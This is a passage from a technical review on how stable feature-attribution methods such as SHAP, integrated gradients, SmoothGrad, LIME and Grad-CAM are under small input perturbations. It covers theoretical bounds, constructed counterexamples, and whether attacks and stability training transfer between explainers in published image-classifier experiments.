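Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, extend this argument to all explainers that work by removing features. They show that the complete map of Shapley values moves by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,Le$, where $L$ is a slope bound for the entire input space. When the explainer scores patches instead of pixels, the number of patches replaces $d$, so for a 224-by-224 image the factor $2\sqrt{d}$ falls from 448 with pixels to 28 with 16-by-16 patches. On a logistic regression with four features, where they could compute $L$ exactly, the largest movements they found stayed below the bound and grew in proportion when they scaled up the model's coefficients. They call the bound conservative, and their experiments support this.

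The constant also depends on how the explainer fills in the missing values. If it draws them from the data without regard to the features kept, the constant is still $L$. If it draws them from their distribution given the features kept, a small shift in those features also changes the fill-in values. Lin and colleagues then replace $L$ with $L + 2FM$, where $M$ now measures how fast that conditional distribution changes. $M$ can be very large when some features nearly determine others, as neighbouring pixels do. Training the network cannot lower $M$, because it is a property of the data.

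The catch in the basic bound is the phrase "every masked input". The earlier step function already made SHAP jump while IG stayed put. The following continuous version, made up for this purpose, keeps the input gradient and SmoothGrad steady as well:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 4\min\big(s(x_1),\,h(x_2)\big).$$

Here $s$ is 0 up to $x_1=1$, rises linearly to 1 at $x_1 = 1.1$ and stays there, and $h(x_2) = \max(0, 1-2x_2)$. A few ReLU units can compute it exactly. The extra term is non-zero only where $x_1$ is above 1 and $x_2$ is below 0.5. The attacker moves the input from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,1)$, which raises the output from 2 to 2.1.

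The gradient is $(1,1)$ before and after. The lines from the baseline miss the extra term, as they missed the step, so IG only goes from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,1)$. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.15$ moves by less than 0.01, since hardly any noisy copies fall below $x_2 = 0.5$. SHAP needs the outputs at the corners:

| Corner | Output for input $(1,1)$ | Output for input $(1.1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| both features at baseline | 0 | 0 |
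| only $x_1$ kept | 1 | 5.1 |
| only $x_2$ kept | 1 | 1 |
| both kept | 2 | 2.1 |

For the shifted input, the score of $x_1$ is the average of $5.1 - 0$ and $2.1 - 1$, which is 3.1. The score of $x_2$ is the average of $1-0$ and $2.1-5.1$, which is $-1$. SHAP has gone from $(1,1)$ to $(3.1,-1)$, so $x_2$, which had supported the prediction as much as $x_1$, now appears to oppose it. The bound still holds, because the slope between $(1,0)$ and $(1.1,0)$ is 41 and $2Le$ therefore permits a change of about 8. But a penalty on gradient changes near $(1,1)$ is exactly zero for this function, so it does not steer training towards plain $x_1+x_2$. To protect SHAP, training would have to constrain the function at the corners, either directly or through whatever the network generalises from the data.

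Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, assume that the slope bound holds for most pairs of nearby points drawn from the data, rather than for all inputs. They derive the same $2Le$ for each SHAP score, with a somewhat lower probability. Their lemma for carrying the bound over to the masked inputs assumes that the data distribution extends to those inputs. They add that almost no probability is lost when inputs with a feature at exactly zero are vanishingly rare in the data. This seems backwards, because the rarer such inputs are, the less we can infer about them from a bound on the data. If all the data for the function above lie near $(1,1)$, the slope bound holds for every pair with $L=\sqrt2$ and no data point contains a zero, but SHAP still jumps. Their result is sound when the slope bound covers the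 masked inputs.

Stable SHAP scores do not guarantee a stable gradient either. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between $-9$ and 11 within a distance of 0.003, while $f(x)$ stays within 0.01 of $x$. With a single feature and baseline 0, both SHAP and IG must equal $f(x)-f(0)$, so their scores also stay within 0.01 of $x$. SmoothGrad with any noise much wider than the ripple returns 1. An auditor would therefore judge this network unstable from a saliency map but stable from its SHAP scores.

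A slope bound can't show this, since $L = 11$ here, but a second theorem of Lin and colleagues can. If two networks' outputs differ by at most $\eta$ at every masked version of an input, each Shapley score for that input differs by at most $2\eta$ between the networks. So if a network stays within $\eta$ of some smoother function with slope bound $L$, its SHAP scores move by at most $2Le + 4\eta$, however jagged the network is at small scales.

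There is still a route from stable gradients to stable SHAP scores, provided that the gradient is stable everywhere and not just near the data. Suppose the slope at some point is $g$ and the curvature never exceeds $B$. Walk uphill from that point for a distance $g/B$. The slope cannot drop to zero before the end, and the output rises by at least $g^2/2B$. Walking the same distance downhill lowers it by at least as much. The output therefore covers a range of at least $g^2/B$, and as it has to stay between $-F$ and $F$,

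$$g \le \sqrt{2FB} .$$

For a probability, which has a total range of 1, the slope is at most $\sqrt{B}$, and each SHAP score moves by at most $2\sqrt{B}\,e$. A network with low curvature across the whole region that contains the masked inputs, with some margin around them, therefore cannot be steep there, which keeps its SHAP scores stable too. Low curvature near the training images alone does not guarantee this.

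### When LIME equals SmoothGrad

Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and C-LIME, their version of LIME, give the same explanation on average. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of greying out patches. It then fits a linear model to the network's outputs by ordinary least squares, with equal weight on every sample and no limit on the number of non-zero coefficients.

The proof takes two steps. Let $a = x+\epsilon$ be a noisy copy of the input, with noise covariance $\Sigma$. The coefficients $w$ that minimise the average of $(f(a) - w\cdot a - c)^2$ are those of any linear regression:

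$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big).$$

Stein's lemma, a property of the normal distribution, then gives $\mathrm{cov}(a,f(a)) = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$. The two covariance matrices cancel, leaving $w = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$, which is SmoothGrad. For $f(x)=x^2$ in one dimension, both sides equal $2x$. C-LIME therefore recovers the average gradient without computing any gradients, and every bound on SmoothGrad also holds for C-LIME.

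SmoothGrad and C-LIME give exactly the same explanation only with unlimited samples. On three datasets with 2, 11 and 15 features, Agarwal and colleagues found that the two explanations were close after about 100 perturbations, and that SmoothGrad was steadier when there were few samples. An image with 150,528 values would require many more samples, because a regression with one coefficient per value has no unique solution until there are more samples than values. Their theoretical sample size for C-LIME also grows slightly faster than the number of features.

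A network with stable SmoothGrad maps can still have unstable LIME maps, because the LIME that people run on images is not C-LIME. This LIME greys out patches, so its samples are corners of the same box that SHAP uses. They don't follow a normal distribution, so Stein's lemma does not apply, and the regression compares outputs at distant points instead of recovering local slopes. The two versions disagree even on a linear function $f(x) = w\cdot x$. C-LIME returns $w_i$ for pixel $i$, while LIME with one pixel per patch returns $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, where $b_i$ is the grey value. On the constructed function above, SmoothGrad stays within about 0.01 of $(1,1)$ at both inputs. LIME with one feature per patch, baseline $(0,0)$ and equal weights on the four masks gives the same scores as SHAP, so it jumps to $(3.1,-1)$.

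So whether a stable gradient guarantees that another explainer is stable depends mainly on how far that explainer moves from the input, and less on whether it uses gradients.

Lin and colleagues give a suitable bound for patch-based LIME. Without the limit on non-zero coefficients, each LIME score is a fixed weighted sum of the outputs at masked inputs, as is a Shapley score. They computed the weights for LIME's default settings with 10 to 25 features and found them almost identical to those of the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all subsets equally. Each Banzhaf score changes by at most $2Le$.

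In practice, LIME can exceed this bound for reasons unrelated to the network. The software computes the patches from the image, so a perturbation might move their borders and change what the scores refer to. When LIME selects a limited number of patches, it can also switch one for another if the two are nearly tied. The random masks add some variation too. An unstable LIME map is therefore weaker evidence against a network than an unstable SHAP map computed exactly.

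### Why no bound on the output covers Grad-CAM

All the explainers discussed so far depend only on the function from input to output. Two networks that compute the same function get the same input gradients, IG, SmoothGrad and SHAP scores, and the same LIME scores if the masks match. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and treat it as an axiom, and Lin and colleagues point out that every removal-based explainer has it. Grad-CAM lacks it because it also uses the activations of an inner layer.

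We can again use the common design that averages each feature map before a single linear layer. We add a channel $C$ and a copy $C'$ with the same activations shifted by one cell, and give them weights $+1$ and $-1$ in the linear layer. A convolution can produce this shift, as long as no activations fall off the edge. The two channels always have the same average, so their contributions cancel for every input, and neither the output nor its input gradients change. The Grad-CAM map does change, because it adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell, and the shifted activations don't cancel at each cell.

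In a grid of four cells in a row, leaving out a common factor, it might look like this:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original heat map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Contribution of $C$ | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution of $C'$ | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| New heat map, negative values set to 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The brightest cell has moved from the right end to the left. Now let $C$ be a detector that is inactive at $x$ and fully active at $x+\delta$. The heat map still jumps under a tiny shift even if the output is linear, with $B=0$ everywhere, so no condition on $f$ can rule this out.

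A stability guarantee for Grad-CAM needs conditions on the inner layer. In the pooled design, the weights $\alpha_k$ are constant. If the stacked feature maps move by at most $L_A$ per unit of distance, the heat map moves by at most $\|\alpha\|L_A e$ over a distance $e$, and setting negative values to zero cannot increase that. When more layers sit between the feature maps and the output, the weights can also change, so the bound needs a limit on the curvature of those later layers. A penalty on the input gradient does not by itself limit $L_A$ or this curvature. It constrains the channels' combined effect on the output, and the cancelling pair shows that channels can be very unstable while their effects on the output cancel. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such a pair, so experiments are needed to determine whether stability training helps Grad-CAM in practice.

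## In an ordinary network, does a perturbation aimed at one explainer disturb the others?

The bounds describe what could happen in the worst case. Researchers can measure how often different explainers share a weakness in real networks, without any stability training, by computing a perturbation against one explainer and then generating the other explainers' maps for the same perturbed image. If those maps change too, the explainers share a weakness, and training that fixes it could help all of them. If disturbing each explainer takes a separate perturbation, each may also need its own defence.

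Here, a direct perturbation is aimed at the explainer under test, and an indirect one is aimed at a different explainer. The effect of an indirect perturbation means little unless it is compared with the effects of a direct perturbation and of random perturbations of the same size. Most experiments lack the random comparison.

### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

Wang and colleagues ran a mass-centre attack on the saliency map alone, using 200 ImageNet photographs and a normally trained ResNet-50, and measured how far four explainers' maps moved. The fourth explainer, Uniform Gradient, is their variant of SmoothGrad that draws its noisy copies from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. They ran the attack with perturbation limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels and reported the area under the curve of cosine distance against the logarithm of the limit. The curve spans three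 doublings, so dividing an area by three gives the average distance. The table shows these areas beside those for direct attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Explainer | Mass-centre attack on the saliency map | Direct top-$k$ attack | Direct attack towards a prescribed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
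| Uniform Gradient | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Perturbations aimed at the saliency map damaged integrated gradients (IG), SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient about as much as perturbations aimed directly at each of them. This could mean that the weakness is completely shared, or that the direct attacks were weak. An ideal direct attack does at least as much damage as an indirect one, because the attacker could always reuse the indirect perturbation.

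Cosine distance can't settle this, since none of the three attacks is designed to maximise it. Top-$k$ intersection is a better test because the top-$k$ attack is designed to lower it. Identical maps would give an area of 3. The direct top-$k$ attack lowered IG's area to 1.05, and the perturbations aimed at the saliency map lowered it to 1.01. Even on the saliency map, the mass-centre attack lowered the intersection slightly further than the top-$k$ attack did, to 0.71 against 0.73. The gaps are tiny and the two sets of images differ, but a strong direct attack should have lowered the intersection clearly further than the others. These attacks ran for only 50 steps, where Ghorbani and colleagues used 300, so I wouldn't be surprised if a better attack on IG disturbed it much more than the table suggests.

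Wang and colleagues report no test with random noise, so their results could mean either that the explainers share a weakness or that almost any perturbation of this size moves the maps about this far. The maps were also more alike than you would expect from their names, because the saliency map, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient were all multiplied by the input, a factor that IG with a black baseline already contains.

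An experiment on chest radiographs gives better evidence that the weakness is real. It ran in the opposite direction, with perturbations that pushed the IG map towards a chosen target without changing the classifier's diagnostic performance. Random noise might scramble a map, but it would be unlikely to steer one towards a chosen pattern. On a ResNet-152 network, the perturbed IG maps reached a structural similarity of 0.93 to the target, where 1 means the images are identical. The saliency maps of the same images reached 0.89, compared with 0.94 when the perturbations were aimed at saliency directly. On a second network, DenseNet-121, the saliency maps reached 0.90. XRAI, an explainer that adds up IG scores over regions of the image, also moved towards the target, reaching 0.76 compared with 0.85 when it was targeted directly.

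The theory allowed for this sharing but didn't require it. Shifting the input also shifts the line that runs to it from the baseline, so a perturbation that changes the slopes at the image may also change many of the slopes further back along the line.

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) supplies the missing comparison with random perturbations. It replaced words with synonyms so that the predicted class stayed the same but the words' scores changed. The explainers were saliency maps, IG and attention weights, the last of which record how strongly a network draws on each word when it processes the others. Replacements chosen for one combination of network and explainer also disturbed other combinations. With about a tenth of the words replaced, some of these transferred replacements lowered the correlation between old and new maps by roughly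 0.4 more than random synonyms did. Replacements tested on the combination they were chosen for lowered it considerably further. Because the comparison mixes changes of explainer with changes of network, it cannot give a figure for any single pair of explainers.

### SmoothGrad moves, but perhaps not because of the attack

Every row of the table comes from the same network and only the explainer changes, so the experiment does not test whether models with smoother geometry are less exposed to perturbations aimed at another explainer. Wang and colleagues infer this from the low figures for SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient. They have a reason to mention geometry, since SmoothGrad is the gradient of a blurred version of the function. But direct attacks moved SmoothGrad just as little. Its figure was 0.47 under perturbations aimed at another explainer and 0.47 or 0.49 under direct attacks, so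 relative to direct damage the perturbations carried over in full. Testing the claim would require applying direct and indirect perturbations to both an ordinary network and a smoother one.

Some of that 0.47 may not come from the perturbations at all. SmoothGrad averaged 50 random copies of each image, so two runs on the same unperturbed image would already give different maps if each run drew fresh noise. Let $a$ be the length of the exact SmoothGrad map and $s$ the typical distance between one noisy copy's gradient and that map. In a space with this many dimensions, the random errors of two runs are almost perpendicular to each other and to the map, so the cosine distance between the runs is about

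$$\frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = \frac{s^2}{50\,a^2}.$$

The area of 0.47 corresponds to an average distance of 0.16, which this formula gives when $s$ is about three times $a$. The gradients of image networks are jumpy enough that they could plausibly vary that much.

Results on medical images hint that this happens in practice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues attacked each explainer directly and also tried ordinary image corruption. For a ResNet-50 on photographs of skin lesions, the structural similarity between SmoothGrad maps before and after was 0.62 under attack, 0.62 with reduced contrast, 0.61 with JPEG compression and 0.61 with speckle noise. For Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps differently, the corresponding figures were 0.53, 0.95, 0.78 and 0.78. SmoothGrad's similarity hardly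 depends on what was done to the image, which suggests that much of the difference between its maps comes from its own random noise. Comparing two SmoothGrad runs on the clean image would settle this with little computation.

On the chest radiographs, perturbations aimed at IG changed the ResNet-152's SmoothGrad maps almost as much as perturbations aimed directly at SmoothGrad, leaving a similarity to the original maps of 0.58, compared with an average of 0.49. But the maps were much less similar to the target, at 0.27 compared with 0.82 for direct perturbations. So an attacker who controls the IG map does not necessarily control the SmoothGrad map, although it may still change.

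### Grad-CAM usually needs its own perturbation

On the same radiographs, Grad-CAM maps stayed much closer to their originals. The similarity was 0.75 on ResNet-152 and 0.70 on DenseNet-121 after perturbations aimed at IG, but averaged 0.32 on both networks after perturbations aimed at Grad-CAM itself. Similarity to the target was 0.28 on DenseNet-121 and 0.60 on ResNet-152, but without the values from before the attack, it is unclear whether the perturbation pulled the maps towards the target or these coarse maps already resembled it.

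An explainer that resists perturbations aimed at another explainer may still be unstable under perturbations aimed at it. When Repetto and colleagues attacked Grad-CAM++ directly, changing no pixel value by more than 2 grey levels out of 255, the average similarity of its maps fell to between 0.23 and 0.54, depending on the network and dataset. An auditor who tried only perturbations made for IG could easily mistake Grad-CAM for a stable explainer. The separation between IG and Grad-CAM also fits Grad-CAM's dependence on inner activations, which the function from input to output does not determine.

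Two explainers can also respond differently to the same perturbation when both send a signal backwards through the network. In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) perturbed 100 ImageNet images so that Guided Backpropagation would produce a prescribed map on a VGG-16 network. This explainer computes an input gradient but discards negative signals at each ReLU as it propagates backwards. They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. For most images, the LRP map moved less towards the target than the Guided Backpropagation map. They show this result in a scatter plot without giving an average, and they did not include Grad-CAM.

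### Holding one map still while the prediction changes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, studied the reverse problem. Their perturbations changed the predicted class of a ResNet while keeping one explainer's map as it was, and they checked whether the other maps also stayed put. As a comparison they used PGD, a standard attack that changes the prediction and ignores explanations. Besides the saliency map they tested three explainers:

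- CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, which equals it up to scaling in networks that average each feature map before one linear layer;
- MASK, which searches for a small part of the image whose replacement lowers the class score;
- RTS, a second network trained to predict such a mask in one pass.

The figures are average absolute differences between the maps before and after, so a low value means that a map stayed put.

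| Map measured | Saliency map held still | CAM held still | MASK held still | RTS held still | No map held still (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbations carry over poorly, no better than PGD, which is true of those that preserved the saliency map but too sweeping for those that preserved CAM. Preserving the saliency map left CAM and RTS slightly further from their originals than PGD did. Preserving CAM left MASK about a third closer to its original than PGD did, and RTS about two fifths closer. Preserving MASK left the RTS map much further from its original, although both explainers are designed to find a decisive region.

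This report does not count these differences as instability, because a map may rightly change when the prediction does. But they show that one explainer's map can stay almost fixed while others change, as would happen with masking. A similar test in the radiograph experiment again found that the IG and saliency maps are linked. When perturbations reversed ResNet-152's diagnoses but preserved the IG map, the saliency maps' average similarity was 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 when the perturbations preserved the saliency map itself. On DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM's similarity fell from 0.81 to 0.60 in the same comparison. Changed predictions require the same caution in time series. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), attacks on the prediction alone also shifted the maps of several explainers.

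None of these experiments includes LIME or SHAP. MASK is the most similar method tested, since it also alters parts of the image and observes the output, but its search procedure could be unstable for reasons that do not apply to SHAP.

### One perturbation designed for several explainers

An indirect perturbation can fail even when the two explainers share a weakness, because the attacker never tried to disturb the second explainer. A different perturbation might upset both. Rieger and Hansen come close to testing this. They scaled the saliency, Guided Backpropagation and LRP maps so that each map's scores add up to one, averaged the maps, and attacked the average with full knowledge of how it was built.

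Direct attacks raised the correlation with the target map by 0.54 for the average, compared with 0.74 for the saliency map, 0.77 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.81 for LRP. Rieger and Hansen take this as evidence that averaging protects against attacks, but some of the apparent protection may come from the smaller perturbation used on the average. The mean squared change to the image was 0.0013 for the average, half that for the saliency map and about an eighth of that for Guided Backpropagation.

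Their second attack tried to remove all relevance from a central square covering a quarter of the image. The square's share of the averaged map fell from 37 percent to 5.1 percent. If the maps have no negative entries, none of the three explainers can have kept more than 15.3 percent (three times the average) in the square, compared with between 34 and 41 percent before the attack. The same perturbation therefore removed more than half of the central relevance from all three maps, including those of Guided Backpropagation and LRP, the pair for which indirect perturbations worked poorly.

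Explainers can therefore share a weakness that does not show up when a perturbation targets only one of them. So an auditor needs to attack a held-out explainer directly, even if its maps stay the same under every perturbation made for the trained explainer.

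## When training targets gradients, do other gradient-based maps become stable?

Several groups have trained networks to stabilise the maps of one gradient-based explainer and then attacked the maps of others. The other maps usually became more stable too, often by about as much as the maps targeted in training. But adversarial training, whose loss has no term for explanations, produced much of the same gain, and in a few cases nearly all of it.

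### Four explainers on the same networks

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then attacked four explainers on 500 images, running a separate search for each explainer. They compared networks trained normally, with adversarial training, with their own curvature penalty (SSR), and with IG-NORM, the version of RAR without built-in adversarial training. The table gives the results of the top-k attack.

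| Training | Training accuracy | Saliency map | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial | 82.9% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| SSR | 81.2% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| IG-NORM | 49.5% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Each figure is again an area over perturbation limits from 2 to 16 grey levels, so a third of it is the average cosine distance. Maps at right angles to each other would score 3. For the normal network's saliency map, the average distance is 0.23, which corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees between the maps before and after perturbation. IG-NORM reduces the distance to 0.04, or about 16 degrees.

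IG-NORM cut the distance by 90 percent for integrated gradients (IG) and by 81 to 88 percent for the other three maps. SSR, whose penalty is closest to the saliency map, cut it by 36 percent for that map and by 42 to 44 percent for the others. A second attack, which pushed the maps towards a prescribed target, produced similar results.

During training, IG-NORM searched for bad neighbours within 8 grey levels per pixel value. SmoothGrad used noise of 10 percent of the pixel range, so a typical noisy copy lies about three times as far from the image as the farthest corner of that search region. The fall from 0.62 to 0.12 in the SmoothGrad column requires the slopes in this wider region to agree better than they did in the normal network. This holds whether the normal network's maps moved because of the attack or because of SmoothGrad's own random noise. IG-NORM therefore changed the function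 well outside the region it searched.

The evidence for SSR is weaker than the table suggests, because the adversarial training it is compared with used very small perturbations. Wang and colleagues limited the training perturbation to a total length of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Changing a single value by one grey level already exceeds that limit, while even their weakest attribution attack can move the image more than 400 times as far. They mention that adversarial training gave much better stability when they rescaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same limit 255 times looser. The adversarially trained network in the table is thus close to a second normally trained one, and the differences between their two rows may largely reflect chance or the length of training. On IG, the adversarially trained network's 0.36 is practically the same as SSR's 0.35. SSR still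 has a clear lead on the saliency map and SmoothGrad, but Wang and colleagues measured variation between training runs only for SSR, with eleven networks and only on the saliency map.

Top-k intersection, with $k=20$, ranks the methods similarly. On average, 17 percent of the normal network's top saliency pixels stayed in the top k after the attack, compared with 23 percent for SSR and 52 percent for IG-NORM. For Uniform Gradient, the normal network already scored 98 percent, which left almost no room for improvement. That score is hard to believe, because Uniform Gradient used noise of only 4 grey levels on CIFAR-10, so its maps should resemble saliency maps. The two explainers also have nearly the same cosine distances and identical rank correlations. The gap between 98 and 17 percent therefore suggests a problem in how top-k intersection was computed, and it is safer to ignore those scores.

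### What the loss of accuracy changes

IG-NORM's network classified only 49.5 percent of its training images correctly. Its maps were stable, but a network can get stable maps by learning less. In the extreme case of a linear classifier, saliency and SmoothGrad maps cannot change when the input does. A network that has fitted only half of its training data may be closer to linear. This would count as changed geometry rather than masking, but it would be of little use to the supplier, who has to deliver a network that works.

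Selection adds to the problem because Wang and colleagues report the best of several attempts with IG-NORM, which they found depended heavily on the initial weights.

However, poor accuracy does not automatically bring stability. Raising the weight of SSR's penalty from 0.3 to 0.9 cut training accuracy from 81 to 62 percent and did not reliably improve top-k intersection. RAR also does not always reduce accuracy so sharply. In the original experiments of Chen and colleagues, IG-NORM scored 85.3 percent on photographs of flowers, compared with 86.8 percent for normal training. The 49.5 percent on CIFAR-10 probably reflects poor optimisation rather than an unavoidable effect of the penalty.

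Better evidence comes from networks that stayed accurate. Chen and colleagues tested IG-SUM-NORM, which combines adversarial training with the attribution penalty. On four datasets, networks trained with it were 0.8 to 5.4 percentage points less accurate than normally trained ones. ART, which aligns the input gradient with the image, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.3 to 89.8 percent. AAT, which penalises changes in ordinary IG maps from a black baseline, lowered accuracy by less than one point on handwritten digits in the test described below. All of these networks show some transfer, so underfitting cannot be the general explanation.

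The figures of Chen and colleagues also have a smaller bias, because they cover only the images that a network classifies correctly. A less accurate network is therefore tested on slightly easier images. On the flower test set of 136 images, the normal network classified 118 correctly and IG-SUM-NORM classified 112. This difference of six images is far too small to explain a gain of 59 points.

### Gains on trained and held-out explainers

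The next table shows each network's gain in top-k intersection, in percentage points, over a normally trained network and, where possible, over an adversarially trained one from the same experiment. The results from Wang and colleagues are averaged over the perturbation limits and leave out their adversarially trained network. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Training and data | Trained explainer | Gain over normal | Gain over adversarial | Held-out explainer | Gain over normal | Gain over adversarial |
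|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-NORM, CIFAR-10 | IG | 38 | – | Saliency map | 35 | – |
| IG-NORM, CIFAR-10 | IG | 38 | – | SmoothGrad | 32 | – |
| SSR, CIFAR-10 | Saliency map | 6 | – | IG | 7 | – |
| SSR, CIFAR-10 | Saliency map | 6 | – | SmoothGrad | 10 | – |
| ART, CIFAR-10 | Saliency map | 62 | 21 | IG | 53 | 24 |
| ART, CIFAR-10 | Saliency map | 62 | 21 | GradSHAP | 44 | 3 |
| IG-SUM-NORM, MNIST | IG | 26 | 10 | Saliency map | 45 | 14 |
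| IG-SUM-NORM, Fashion-MNIST | IG | 33 | 26 | Saliency map | 33 | −3 |
| IG-SUM-NORM, traffic signs | IG | 20 | 5 | Saliency map | 24 | 5 |
| IG-SUM-NORM, flowers | IG | 58 | 10 | Saliency map | 59 | 11 |
| AAT, MNIST | IG | 33 | 24 | Saliency map | 18 | 11 |

Comparisons between rows are risky. Singh and colleagues used a larger network than Chen and colleagues, and their normally trained network scored 38 percent on the flowers, compared with 8 percent in the earlier experiment. Yet their results table lists the old IG-NORM figures beside those for their own networks, which makes IG-NORM look much less effective than it was against its own baseline.

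Every held-out explainer was more stable than under normal training, and in six of the eleven rows it improved at least as much as the explainer used in training. This is partly because the saliency map had more room to improve. On MNIST, it started at 17 percent, little more than the 13 percent expected by chance, while IG started at 47 percent. Training with IG-SUM-NORM raised the saliency map to 62 percent and IG to 72 percent, so the held-out saliency map was still less stable than IG.

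The transfer is also partly because RAR uses a short path from the image to its neighbour, which constrains the slopes right around the image. The saliency map is therefore arguably closer to what RAR actually targets than an ordinary IG map is, so the strong transfer in those rows is less surprising.

AAT does use the path from black, and only about half of its gain carried over to saliency maps. Ivankay and colleagues compared the saliency maps of networks that started from seven kinds of initial weights. Top-k intersection averaged 18 percent with normal training and 36 percent with AAT, and AAT scored higher for every kind of initial weights. Kendall's tau rose only from 0.13 to 0.25, whereas for IG, in their main comparison, it had risen from 0.10 to 0.72. This can happen because the slope at the image itself has almost no weight in IG's average, so training can steady the average while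 that slope still varies.

In their remaining experiments, on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a reduced version of ImageNet, Ivankay and colleagues tested AAT only on the explanation method it was trained to stabilise. On the reduced ImageNet, AAT raised the top-k intersection of IG maps from 8 to 91 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, but this result doesn't show whether the stability transfers to other methods.

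### How much of the gain comes from the explanation term?

Adversarial training on its own raised the stability of all three explainers in the ART experiment. These are the full top-k figures for CIFAR-10, from the published version of the paper:

| Training | Saliency map | Integrated gradients | GradSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.72 | 40.25 | 4.50 |
| Adversarial | 54.80 | 69.00 | 45.05 |
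| ART | 76.07 | 92.90 | 48.31 |

GradSHAP improves more than tenfold under ART compared with normal training, but adversarial training alone accounts for about 41 of the 44 points gained. On IG, ART adds another 24 points beyond adversarial training, so its extra benefit reaches one held-out explainer.

Chen and colleagues found similar results. On MNIST, traffic signs and flowers, adversarial training alone gave 70 to 80 percent of IG-SUM-NORM's gain on the saliency map. On Fashion-MNIST it did better than IG-SUM-NORM, with 58.4 percent against 54.9 percent.

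This overlap follows partly from how the methods work. IG-SUM-NORM contains adversarial training by design, and ART computes its classification loss on a perturbed image. Even IG-NORM, which computes that loss on the clean image, limits the damage an adversary can do. The IG scores in its penalty add up to $\ell(\tilde{x}) - \ell(x)$, and the sum of their absolute values is at least as large, so

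$$\ell(x) + \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to \tilde{x})\big\|_1 \ \ge\ \ell(\tilde{x}).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, which Chen and colleagues used on MNIST, IG-NORM therefore minimises an upper bound on the adversarial training loss. In their tests on adversarially perturbed MNIST digits, the IG-NORM network classified 81 percent correctly and the normal network none.

AAT separates the two effects better because it has no adversarial component. In the saliency experiment, its networks classified only 4 to 9 percent of adversarially perturbed digits correctly, compared with 89 to 94 percent for adversarially trained networks, so adversarial robustness can't explain the gain on saliency maps. This gain is the clearest evidence here that an explanation penalty can itself stabilise a held-out explainer, though the experiment used a small network and an easy dataset.

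The same experiment is a reason not to rely on single networks. Depending on the initial weights, adversarially trained networks had a saliency top-k intersection from 11 to 40 percent and a tau from 0.01 to 0.55. With one kind of initial weights, adversarial training beat AAT, 40 percent to AAT's 33 percent, and with another it was no better than normal training. All of these networks had nearly the same accuracy on clean images. If results vary as much in other experiments, IG-SUM-NORM's 14-point lead over adversarial training on MNIST saliency maps could be due to chance.

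### Where the extra gain does not carry over

The most interesting exception is Fashion-MNIST, where IG-SUM-NORM beat adversarial training by 26 points on IG but lost by 3 on the saliency map. Chen and colleagues point out the discrepancy and call for more investigation. We would expect this result if the explanation term had stabilised IG but not the slope at the image. That would be a form of masking on top of a general improvement from adversarial training.

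The way Chen and colleagues chose their settings could also explain some of the gap between trained and held-out explainers, although 26 points is a lot to explain this way. They tried three weights for their penalty and kept the one that gave the most stable attributions. They chose the number of points in the IG sum in a similar way. On MNIST they tried ten values for that number, from 10 to 100, and the top-k intersection of IG-NORM's maps varied between 60 and 71 percent with no clear trend. At 100 points, which should approximate the integral best, it was 60 percent, lower than the 63 percent of adversarial training. Choosing the setting with the best IG score favours IG and does nothing comparable for the saliency map.

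ART's transfer to IG also depends on the data. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, ART's top-k intersection for IG was 61.4 percent, compared with 60.4 for normal training and 39.7 for adversarial training. Kendall's tau rose from 0.57 to 0.73, so the whole ranking became more stable, but the brightest pixels changed almost as often as before. On the flowers, ART scored 79.8 percent and adversarial training 80.8.

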